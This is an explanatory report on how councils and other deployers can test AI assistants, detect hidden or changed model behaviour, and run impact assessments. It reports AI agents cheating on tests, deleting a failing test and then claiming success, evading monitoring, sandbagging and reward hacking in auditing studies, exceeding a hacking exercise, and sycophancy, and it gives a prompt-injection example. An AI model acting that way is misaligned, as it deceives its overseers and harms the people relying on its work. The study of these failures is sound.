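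| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 88% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 98% | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Over 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% | 96% |

Fifty runs take little work, and for most of these models they would very probably expose the problem to a tester who knows what to look for. A council considering Gemini 3.8 Flash for an agent would have to be quite careless to miss it.

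The precise percentages are less reliable. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Over that range, the chance of seeing at least one case in fifty runs goes from 45% to 98%. The rates are also averages over scenarios that may differ a lot, so the independence problem applies here too. An assistant that only drafts letters has far fewer opportunities to cheat than an agent that can delete files, so the council's own fifty runs are unlikely to be comparable.

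A model that does well on tests for cheating may still behave badly in other ways. Indirect prompt injection, for example, means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. A tenant's email to the council could contain a line telling the assistant to mark the case as urgent. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting such attacks, although they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A council should probably care more about injection than cheating if its assistant reads emails from the public but can't act by itself.

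If tests reveal cheating, a deployer can instruct the model to stop, but it then needs to repeat the tests with the instruction in place and look for new kinds of failure as well as the original one. Dreadnode tested such instructions, the strictest of which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Kouremetis reports that cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but that it rose for four of the models. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

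### Customers who found faults

The clearest recent case of a customer's test exposing a flaw in a supplier's model is the discovery of racial bias in the UK police's face search algorithm. But the customer was a national government, a national laboratory ran the test, and the police had already been using the algorithm for about two years.

Published cases in which an ordinary customer caught a model's fault before launch are very hard to find. Customers may seldom run such tests, the tests may seldom work, or customers may have little reason to publicise them. A hospital that rejects a transcription tool after a bad trial can buy a different one, and it may have promised to keep the results confidential. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

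People notice failures when they use a product. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. The reports are unverified, and they don't show how many failures users overlooked.

Transluce, a research organisation that also makes software for analysing AI agents, came closer to what a careful deployer might do. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from Transluce's own use. Around 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the set of tests.

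If 2% of sessions contain such a case, about 150 sessions give a 95% chance of including at least one. Many software teams would reach that number in a week. But a developer who reads only the agent's summary wouldn't recognise the problem, because the summary itself is wrong. Transluce found these cases by examining records of what the agents had done. The council could do the same only if the software company lets it see the assistant's records, including which documents the search tool retrieved.

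Outside testers can also find serious misbehaviour in a small number of runs if they happen to create the right conditions. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate (about 21%), ten runs would have had a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

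UK AISI isn't a customer, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that come with its general-release models. A council couldn't have run this test and would have no reason to. The case is still encouraging for outside testing in general, because UK AISI didn't build the model and needed only 43 attempts. But such tests are hard to plan, because few deployers could guess which unusual exercise would bring out the behaviour.

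### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Anyone who checks the right output and knows the right answer can see the faults described so far. A harder question is whether testers can discover that a model has been pursuing an aim they weren't told about. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a game built around a model in which they had planted the fault themselves.

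Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents about flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. It had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

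Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective within the three days allowed. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can sometimes interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

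This result is discouraging for deployers, but the experiment was small. Only one team had a customer's level of access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which it needed more. The teams may also have differed in skill.

The teams had a harder task than a council in one way, because to win they had to explain why the model behaved strangely. A council or hospital can act on the behaviour alone. If an assistant keeps recommending chocolate to diabetic patients, a hospital can stop using it without understanding reward models. But the teams also had an advantage, because they knew they were playing an auditing game and could spend days on one model, while a housing office first has to decide whether to investigate at all.

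Later work has mostly tried to automate such audits. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the same hidden-objective problem. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Repeating the investigation helped for much the same reason that fifty pilot tests work better than one.

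*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), gives more encouraging results for black-box tests, which use only what goes into a model and what comes out. It contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, which the models don't disclose when asked. An AI investigator did best with black-box tools that used other models to generate many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model could help, but less so for this investigator. A deployer may therefore be able to do more with ordinary access than the fourth team's failure suggests, if it has someone who can set up such a system.

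Black-box tests do worse when a model conceals what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, and its black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Extra training revealed the hidden abilities more reliably, but a customer who rents a closed model usually can't train it that way.

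In all four studies, researchers deliberately introduced the faults. Accidental faults may be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide them, or harder, because nobody knows they exist.

### Levels of access to a model

The council's caseworkers, the fourth auditing team and METR's evaluators all tested language models, but they could see very different things.

| Access | What the tester can do with it | Who has had it |
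|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Try the assistant by hand and read its answers | Most deployers |
| The model through an API | Run thousands of tests automatically, write its instructions, compare it with other models | Paying customers of a developer; the fourth auditing team |
| The model with fewer safeguards, or with its full reasoning visible | See behaviour that filters would block, or the reasoning before an action | UK AISI; METR |
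| Weights and training data | Examine internal activity, retrain the model, search for the source of a behaviour | The three successful auditing teams |
| The developer's private records and staff | Read about past incidents and unpublished tests, and ask questions | METR |

These levels are only roughly ordered. A tester with a company's private reports may have no access to the weights, while anyone can download an open model's weights but seldom its training data. A council that buys a finished product can often move up one level at little cost by renting the same model directly from the developer.

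METR's access has grown quickly. Anthropic gave it unredacted drafts and other internal material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October 2026, Anthropic started giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

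No developer could do this for thousands of customers, and most customers wouldn't know how to use it. But METR's experience is useful for judging what customers can achieve, because its staff have far more access and expertise than any council.

### What METR could not rule out

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, a tendency to act against what their developers or users intend. It thought severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument also covered misalignment that appears only in some contexts, but Anthropic listed as a limitation that such cases might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expected.

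In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

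They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that these methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would suppose. A council that relied on the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably.

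Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's report. They wrote it under an older agreement, without the access that the six METR staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

More access doesn't necessarily settle such questions. In November, METR published two reviews, based on extensive private data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted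 had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it. Readers can't judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Detecting these failures is difficult partly because the methods are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled way exists to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which METR (2026) gave as a reason for caution about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. That assessment also missed some low-severity misbehaviour.

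A council can test quite well whether an assistant gets appeal deadlines right, using fifty enquiries and a caseworker who knows the rule, without settling METR's question about catastrophes. But if specialists with a developer's internal report can't confidently rule out misalignment, a clean pilot isn't enough evidence for an impact assessment to rate the risk of hidden misbehaviour as "low". The assessor would do better to record the number of tests, the kinds of enquiry and the estimated q, and to assume that some faults remain. The council can limit the damage from those faults by deciding which actions, such as sending a letter or closing a repair request, the assistant may take without a person's approval.

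## Models that change after they have been assessed

If the software company switches the housing assistant to a newer model after the council's tests, the assistant will look the same to caseworkers, but the impact assessment will describe a model that no longer writes the letters.

### How a model changes under the same product

The software company can switch to a new version of the model, often by changing one name in its code. The developer can also train a model further without changing its name. Either way, the weights change, so new faults may appear and faults that the council found in its tests may disappear.

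The assistant's behaviour can change even if the weights don't. The software company or the developer may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or add a filter that blocks certain answers. A filter against violent content, for example, could make the assistant leave domestic abuse out of its summary of a tenant's file.

Some products also route requests between models. A company might send short enquiries to a cheap model and long ones to an expensive model from another developer. Two tenants with similar problems could then get letters from different models, and the council's fifty trial enquiries might have reached only one of those models.

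Under the GDPR, the software company needs the council's authorisation before it brings in another company to handle tenants' data. If the council has given a general authorisation, the software company must still tell it about the change and let it object. The council would therefore normally hear about a switch from OpenAI's service to Anthropic's. The rule doesn't cover a new version from the same developer, even though that could change the letters just as much. It also doesn't cover a switch to a different developer's model if an existing cloud supplier runs that model on its own servers.

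### The terms at OpenAI and Microsoft

A software company can rent a model through the developer's API or from a cloud company such as Microsoft, whose Foundry service offers models from several developers. Other deployers give their staff ChatGPT. The table shows the terms that OpenAI published in November 2026 and Microsoft in May, along with OpenAI's recent practice for ChatGPT.

| What the deployer uses | Notice before retirement | Can it stay on one version until then? |
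|---|---|---|
| Generally available model, OpenAI API | At least 6 months | Yes, apart from fixes |
| "chat-latest", OpenAI API | Not applicable | No |
| ChatGPT | 15, 30 and 90 days for three models in 2026 | No |
| Generally available model, Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days | Yes |
| Preview model, Microsoft Foundry | At least 30 days | No, its weights may change |

The 15 days' notice was for GPT-4o. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs (chatbots set up with a customer's own instructions), according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The longer notice periods, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, were for GPT-4.5 and o3.

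OpenAI doesn't always give the six months' notice it promises. On 14 October 2026 it told API customers that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, three months later. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but mentions neither for these models.

A model can also change without a new name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company replaced the model behind "chat-latest" in June, August, October and November 2026, and it recommends other models for products in regular use. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the council had tested the assistant on photographs of damp on 23 September, its results would have been out of date two days later.

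Microsoft keeps the weights of a generally available model fixed and lets most customers choose to upgrade when it picks a new default version, only when the old version retires, or never. If they never upgrade, the service stops working on the retirement date. That date is 18 months after launch, and Microsoft grants no extensions. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a newer generation. On these terms, a council with a five-year contract would change models at least three times, even if each model was the newest available when its supplier adopted it.

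Microsoft sends its notices to the subscription owner. Here the owner is the software company, so the council hears about a change only if the company passes the notice on.

A replacement model can behave differently without producing error messages. A news.baeke.info summary of Microsoft's guidance (2026) warns that a new model may write longer and more hedged summaries, or leave out fields that other software expects, and that users notice such changes before monitoring systems detect them. In *Azure OpenAI GPT40 auto upgrade and retirement*, a customer who asked about an automatic upgrade was told that nothing was wrong with the deployment, and was advised to pin the version and check the model's behaviour periodically.

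### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such updates combine many small changes that staff first test separately. In training, the model's answers become more likely if they score highly on reward signals for things like correctness, helpfulness and safety.

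For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model more sycophantic.

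The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o for a while.

The best warning came from the experts who spend time chatting with each new OpenAI model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this model felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against good quantitative results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

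Users soon noticed the flattery and complained. ChatGPT also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem.

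By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

In a first explanation on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison called the post "relatively thin", and OpenAI published the fuller account on 2 May. It promised to:

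- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Almost everything known about OpenAI's internal tests comes from the company itself, but it was unusually frank about having overruled a warning.

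### What a DPIA from March 2025 could have caught

Suppose a council finished a DPIA in March 2025 for staff use of ChatGPT. An assessor might have predicted flattery in general terms, but nobody at the council could have detected the fault, because the update that caused it didn't exist yet.

The assessor could have found out that the model was likely to change, though. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The assessor could have given the test results an expiry date, or recommended a product built on a fixed, dated version of the model, which would not have received the April update.

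Repeating the tests would have helped only if the council had done it often. A test on one random day each month would have had about a 17% chance (5 ÷ 30) of falling within the five days. A test on one random day each week would have had about a 71% chance (5 ÷ 7), but a test every Wednesday would have missed the episode.

The questions also mattered. A caseworker who asked for the appeal period would probably still have got the right answer. Flattery is more likely to show when the user is wrong, for example if a caseworker writes, "She's exaggerating the damp, isn't she?" when three inspection reports in the file confirm the damp. If the model agrees, the caseworker may be pleased with the assistant, and the tenant may wait longer for a repair.

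### Duties after launch

PANELFIT, a project that wrote guidelines on data protection, points out that a DPIA doesn't end when the processing starts. Under GDPR Article 35(11), the council must check, where necessary, whether its data processing follows its DPIA, "at least when there is a change of the risk".

A model that makes more mistakes changes the risk, so the council would have to carry out a review. But it can't know a review is needed until somebody notices the mistakes. Even then, a narrow review could miss the problem, because a silent update leaves the data, the purpose and the safeguards as the DPIA describes them. The EDPB's draft form has a version log for changes to the assessment. The council could also record the model version there, so that a later reviewer could at least see which model the tests covered.

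Under the AI Act, a deployer must update its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) when it considers that any of the listed elements has changed, but the list doesn't include the model version. Article 26 will require deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention model changes, a deployer could comply without checking for them.

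If monitoring reveals a serious incident, the council must tell the provider first, then the distributor or importer and the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out what the provider does next. It must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than:

- 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident
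- 10 days if somebody has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The software company could follow this rule for its own code, but it does not control the upstream model. If the developer withdraws a faulty version within five days, as OpenAI did, the investigators may be unable to test it.

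Article 73 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission has drafted guidance to help providers prepare their reports (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions.

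A malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to a serious consequence, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A letter with the wrong deadline might qualify if it causes a tenant to miss their appeal. The same error doesn't qualify if a caseworker corrects it before the letter goes out, even though it is equally good evidence of a fault in the model.

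Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Reports under Article 73 go to national authorities and the Commission, and the article doesn't require anyone to warn the other councils that use the same product.

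### Rerunning the same prompts

To catch a silent update, the council needs a trigger for reviewing its DPIA other than a notice from the supplier. If the software company logs the version name returned with each answer, the council can spot a switch to another model, but it can detect further training under the same name only from changes in the assistant's behaviour. The most systematic way to look for these changes is to rerun a fixed set of prompts regularly and after every announced change.

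Suppose the council keeps 100 invented enquiries with known correct answers. In January the assistant gets 4 wrong. In March it gets 13 wrong, and the council compares the two runs prompt by prompt:

| | Right in March | Wrong in March |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in January** | 85 | 11 |
| **Wrong in January** | 2 | 2 |

A few answers will change even if nobody has touched the model, but those changes should go in both directions about equally often. Here 13 answers changed, and 11 of them got worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 11 or more out of 13 getting worse would be:

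(78 + 13 + 1) ÷ 2^13 = 92 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 1.1%

The three numbers at the top give the number of ways to choose which 11, 12 or 13 of the changed answers got worse. A result this unlikely is a good reason to ask the software company what changed, and to have caseworkers check every deadline in the meantime. It doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because the company may have changed the search tool.

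False alarms are manageable if the council doesn't measure too many things. If it runs the set weekly and investigates any result that an unchanged model would produce at most 1% of the time, it should expect a false alarm about once every two years (52 × 1% ≈ 0.5 a year). If it also scores tone, length and eight other qualities in the same way, it should expect about five more a year, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

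At the September price of GPT-6 Sol, running 100 enquiries would cost roughly $2, assuming each came with a long policy attached (about 7,000 tokens, or word fragments, in total) and received a 500-token answer. Staff time costs far more. Reading 100 answers at three minutes each takes five hours, so a weekly run is realistic only if software can check most of them. Software can check a deadline easily, but flattery is hard to detect. Many finished products also have no way to submit prompts automatically, so the software company would have to run the set and share the results. Even then, the testing would need upkeep because evaluation tools can be withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its own tool to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another one.

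Tests for bias may need sensitive data, such as tenants' ethnicity. The European Union's Omnibus extended to deployers a legal basis for using such data, but only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. The council can often avoid using it by testing with invented enquiries that differ only in the tenant's name.

Fixed test sets can reveal differences between models, as Keeta's simulated customer-service cases did. But Keeta was choosing a model rather than watching for a silent change, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an ordinary deployer catching an upstream update this way. Fixed sets can also miss a harmful change. OpenAI had far more test prompts than any council could write, but it missed the flattery because none of them measured it.

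### Complaints and shared reports

Complaints have a better record of revealing model faults. The April update did well in OpenAI's tests and in its trial with users, but within two days of the full release the company had changed its mind because of complaints and early monitoring. A complaint log can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and most councils already keep one. The council would need to add the date, the type of enquiry and, if possible, the model version, so that staff can tell whether complaints increased after a change.

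But ChatGPT had an enormous number of users, many of whom could recognise absurd praise. The housing office has 30 caseworkers, and a tenant given the wrong deadline has no reason to complain until the appeal fails. Complaints also tend to miss faults that people enjoy. The users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering model, and their thumbs-up ratings had probably helped to create it. Caseworkers' corrections to the housing assistant's drafts may be a better signal than complaints, because caseworkers know the rules.

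Sharing reports would partly make up for how little each council sees. Fifty councils together would very probably notice a fault that each would probably miss alone. SURF, for example, has asked for complaints about Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public complaints about GPT-4o worked in much the same way, because people could compare their strange conversations with other people's.

But deployers have reasons not to share what they find. A supplier's contract may forbid customers from publishing test results, tenants' letters contain private information, and councils don't want publicity about their mistakes. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their face search for more than a year before the data protection regulator did. If councils share a full set of test prompts, the prompts may also reach the developer, which could train its next model to pass the tests.

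A useful report can leave out most of the sensitive material. For example, a council could report that since 3 March its assistant has given the wrong deadline in 11 of 100 invented enquiries, and include ten of those enquiries. The report could still be a false alarm, perhaps because the council had uploaded an old policy. The other 49 councils could run the same ten prompts that afternoon to see whether their own assistants make the same mistake.

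## Whether assessments change designs and decisions

The fifth condition is that the finding changes a decision. Other councils may run the ten shared prompts and get the same wrong deadlines, but tenants benefit only if somebody acts on the result.

### What counts as an effect

The council might respond to the assessment by cancelling the project, changing the design (for example, by letting the assistant search only the open case file), or adding a safeguard, such as software that checks every date. It might also file the assessment and launch the product as planned.

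Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) point out in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* that the White House budget office's guidance requires US federal agencies to identify, in each privacy impact assessment (PIA), the choices they made "as a result of performing the PIA". An agency can truthfully report that it made none. A promised safeguard should count only once it works, and organisations don't always go back to check whether it does.

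### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers who make the obvious comparison, between organisations that write thorough assessments and those that write thin ones, could easily mistake the effect of carefulness for the effect of the assessment. Careful organisations probably write better assessments and also design better products.

Suppose 50 careful councils and 50 hurried ones each launch an AI assistant. Careful councils launch a seriously faulty assistant 10% of the time and hurried councils do so 50% of the time, whatever they write in their assessments.

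| | Careful councils | Hurried councils | Faulty launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough assessment | 40 | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 of 50 |
| Thin assessment | 10 | 40 | 1 + 20 = 21 of 50 |

In this example, thorough assessments have no effect on failures. They still seem to cut failures by more than half, because the failure rate is 18% with a thorough assessment and 42% with a thin one.

Missing records can lead researchers to underestimate the effect of assessments. Suppose assessors persuade a council to drop three of ten planned AI products, and the council launches the other seven unchanged. Abandoned projects leave few records, so a researcher may see only the seven unchanged products and conclude that the assessments had no effect.

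An assessment can also have an effect before anyone writes it. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research in which people try to anticipate objections when they must explain themselves to others whose views they don't know. A manager who expects the data protection officer to ask why the assistant needs every tenant's file may limit its access in advance, and the assessment will then record no change.

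A better study would record each council's plan before the assessment starts and follow every project, including the abandoned ones. To separate the effect of the assessment from the effect of the council's carefulness, researchers could randomly choose half the councils to receive an addition to the assessment, such as an independent tester. Where the GDPR requires an assessment, they couldn't include a group without one, but they could still measure what a better assessment achieves.

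### Electronic passports and US-VISIT

The best-known comparison, by Bamberger and Mulligan, is much less controlled than that. It covers two US departments that chose similar technology under the same law, the E-Government Act of 2002. Both wanted to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a scanner can read without contact, into travel documents.

The State Department proposed an electronic passport with an RFID chip in February 2005. The chip would hold the owner's photo and the details printed in the passport, such as name, nationality and date of birth. The main danger was skimming, which means someone nearby reading the chip without the owner's knowledge. Staff had discussed skimming as early as January 2003, but the department's published privacy impact assessment (PIA) was about a page and a half long and didn't mention RFID or any privacy risk. The department ordered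 tests of the passport's vulnerability several months after finishing the PIA.

The public had 45 days to comment on the proposal. The State Department's final rule, *Electronic Passport* (2005), reports that it received 2,335 comments, about 98.5% of them negative. Many people feared that terrorists could use the chip to pick out Americans. The department worked with the standards agency NIST to test physical shields, then added a shielding material to the passport's front cover and spine. It also added an access code that a chip reader must get from the printed page inside, so the passport has to be open before the chip releases its data.

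The changes delayed the programme by about a year. The comments may not have been the only cause of the changes, because the department had ordered the tests in the same month it published the proposal. But the published PIA can hardly have caused them, since it listed no risks to address.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran US-VISIT, a programme that recorded foreign visitors' arrivals and departures. DHS planned to put RFID tags in the form that visitors carry, so that readers at land borders could register people as they left. Each tag would hold only a number, and anyone who skimmed it would need access to a secure database to learn whose it was.

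Bamberger and Mulligan describe two PIAs for the programme, of 8 and 33 pages, which set out the system's structure, threats and safeguards in detail. The department's privacy chief, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, also met privacy and immigration groups. Bamberger and Mulligan report that issues raised in these meetings and in experts' comments influenced later PIAs and the final design, but they don't list the changes. DHS did this even though the budget office's guidance let agencies decide whether to assess systems that hold foreigners' data.

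Washington Technology's *Mixed signals for RFID* (2007) reports that in a one-week test at a border crossing in Blaine, Washington, RFID readers correctly read 14% of 166 tags, against a goal of 70%. Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff told Congress that the test had been unsuccessful, and DHS abandoned the programme at the testing stage.

| | Electronic passport | US-VISIT tags |
|---|---|---|
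| Data on the chip | Photo and printed passport details | A number |
| Published PIA | About 1.5 pages, with no risks | 8 and 33 pages, with threats and safeguards |
| Main privacy safeguards | Shielding and an access code, added after the proposal | Number-only tag and restricted database |
| Outcome | Adopted with changes | Abandoned after poor test results |

Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process greatly helped the scrutiny that ended the RFID plan. They may be right, but the RFID reader missed six tags out of seven, which is enough to explain the decision. It is also unclear whether the PIAs led to the number-only tag or described a choice engineers had already made.

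The comparison is therefore good evidence that the same legal duty can produce very different documents, but weaker evidence that better documents lead to better designs, because the passport also ended up with serious safeguards.

### Why the two departments differed

Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations for DHS's better assessments:

- **Standing.** Kelly reported directly to the head of the department and kept both DHS and the White House from editing PIAs. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of a senior administrator.
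- **Expertise.** Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and other specialists with experience in privacy, and placed privacy officers inside individual programmes, including US-VISIT.
- **Outside pressure.** DHS set up a committee of independent experts who could question its officials in public.

Robert Rosen emphasizes expertise in his review of a later version of the study for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. He argues that specialists have the most influence when they are trusted insiders who join the planning early.

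All three explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The 2008 article names two interviewees, Kelly and Peter Swire, the Clinton White House's former privacy counsellor. Kelly was thus a main source on why her own office succeeded. For the version published in 2012, Wairimu and colleagues count four interviews, with one privacy chief and three former employees, all from DHS. Neither group of interviewees includes anyone from the State Department.

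The dates are also evidence against outside pressure from the committee as an explanation. In 2004, DHS published both of the PIAs that Bamberger and Mulligan measured, but it didn't announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee could have influenced only later work, such as the July 2005 PIA for the RFID trial.

The two programmes also differed in other ways, and two cases are too few to separate all these causes. Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists protecting visitors' privacy as one of US-VISIT's four main goals, so its managers had a reason to care about privacy whoever ran the privacy office. DHS was a new department without settled habits. The State Department had to follow an international standard for passport chips, which left it with fewer choices to discuss.

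Some wider evidence supports the contrast. In 2008, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the Senate that most State Department PIAs were one or two pages long, while those at DHS were 25 to 35. However, Bamberger and Mulligan also cite official figures showing that in the 2006 financial year DHS had no compliant PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one. Kelly left around that time, and the post stayed empty for ten months. The office may have depended on Kelly, or DHS may never have done many good PIAs outside a few prominent programmes.

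*An Examination of the Privacy Impact Assessment* compares the US Postal Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and also describes different approaches to the same duty. This makes it less likely that the difference between the State Department and DHS was a fluke, though it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

Environmental impact statements are probably better evidence for outside pressure. A 1969 US law required agencies to write them, and Bamberger and Mulligan write that many agencies resisted at first. Then a White House council issued detailed guidance, and courts stopped projects whose agencies had not complied. Agency employees credit this oversight with making environmental concerns part of ordinary decisions. By contrast, nobody had challenged a privacy impact assessment in court by the time Bamberger and Mulligan wrote.

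### Assessments of algorithms

Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch Interior Ministry in 2021. It is a set of questions that lawyers, technical staff, managers and others discuss together, normally for about five hours in total. In 2023 the university and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology team, guided 15 pilots of the assessment, eight at municipalities.

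In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) report that participants, including those who had been sceptical, valued the discussions. One said the process had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on". In some pilots, the group found ethical problems serious enough that it had to go back to the people responsible for the algorithm.

These are signs of an effect, but the findings include no count of stopped projects, altered designs or added safeguards. Counting was difficult because Utrecht's team didn't normally see the completed forms. Almost all the organisations assessed an algorithm they had already built or put into use, and some hadn't decided what the assessment was for. The FRAIA form also had no action list, so a group could agree that something was wrong without writing down who would fix it.

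The participants were volunteers, and the organisers had trouble finding enough of them. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the feedback more positive and kept out the most controversial algorithms. In the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), an interview about the pilots, they say that participants are "always positively surprised". That reaction doesn't show whether the discussions led to changes in the algorithms.

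The discussions also had limits as a way to find faults. Staff from Rijks ICT Gilde noticed that groups often only had time to discuss data quality and performance in the abstract. Utrecht's staff thought organisations should investigate these questions afterwards.

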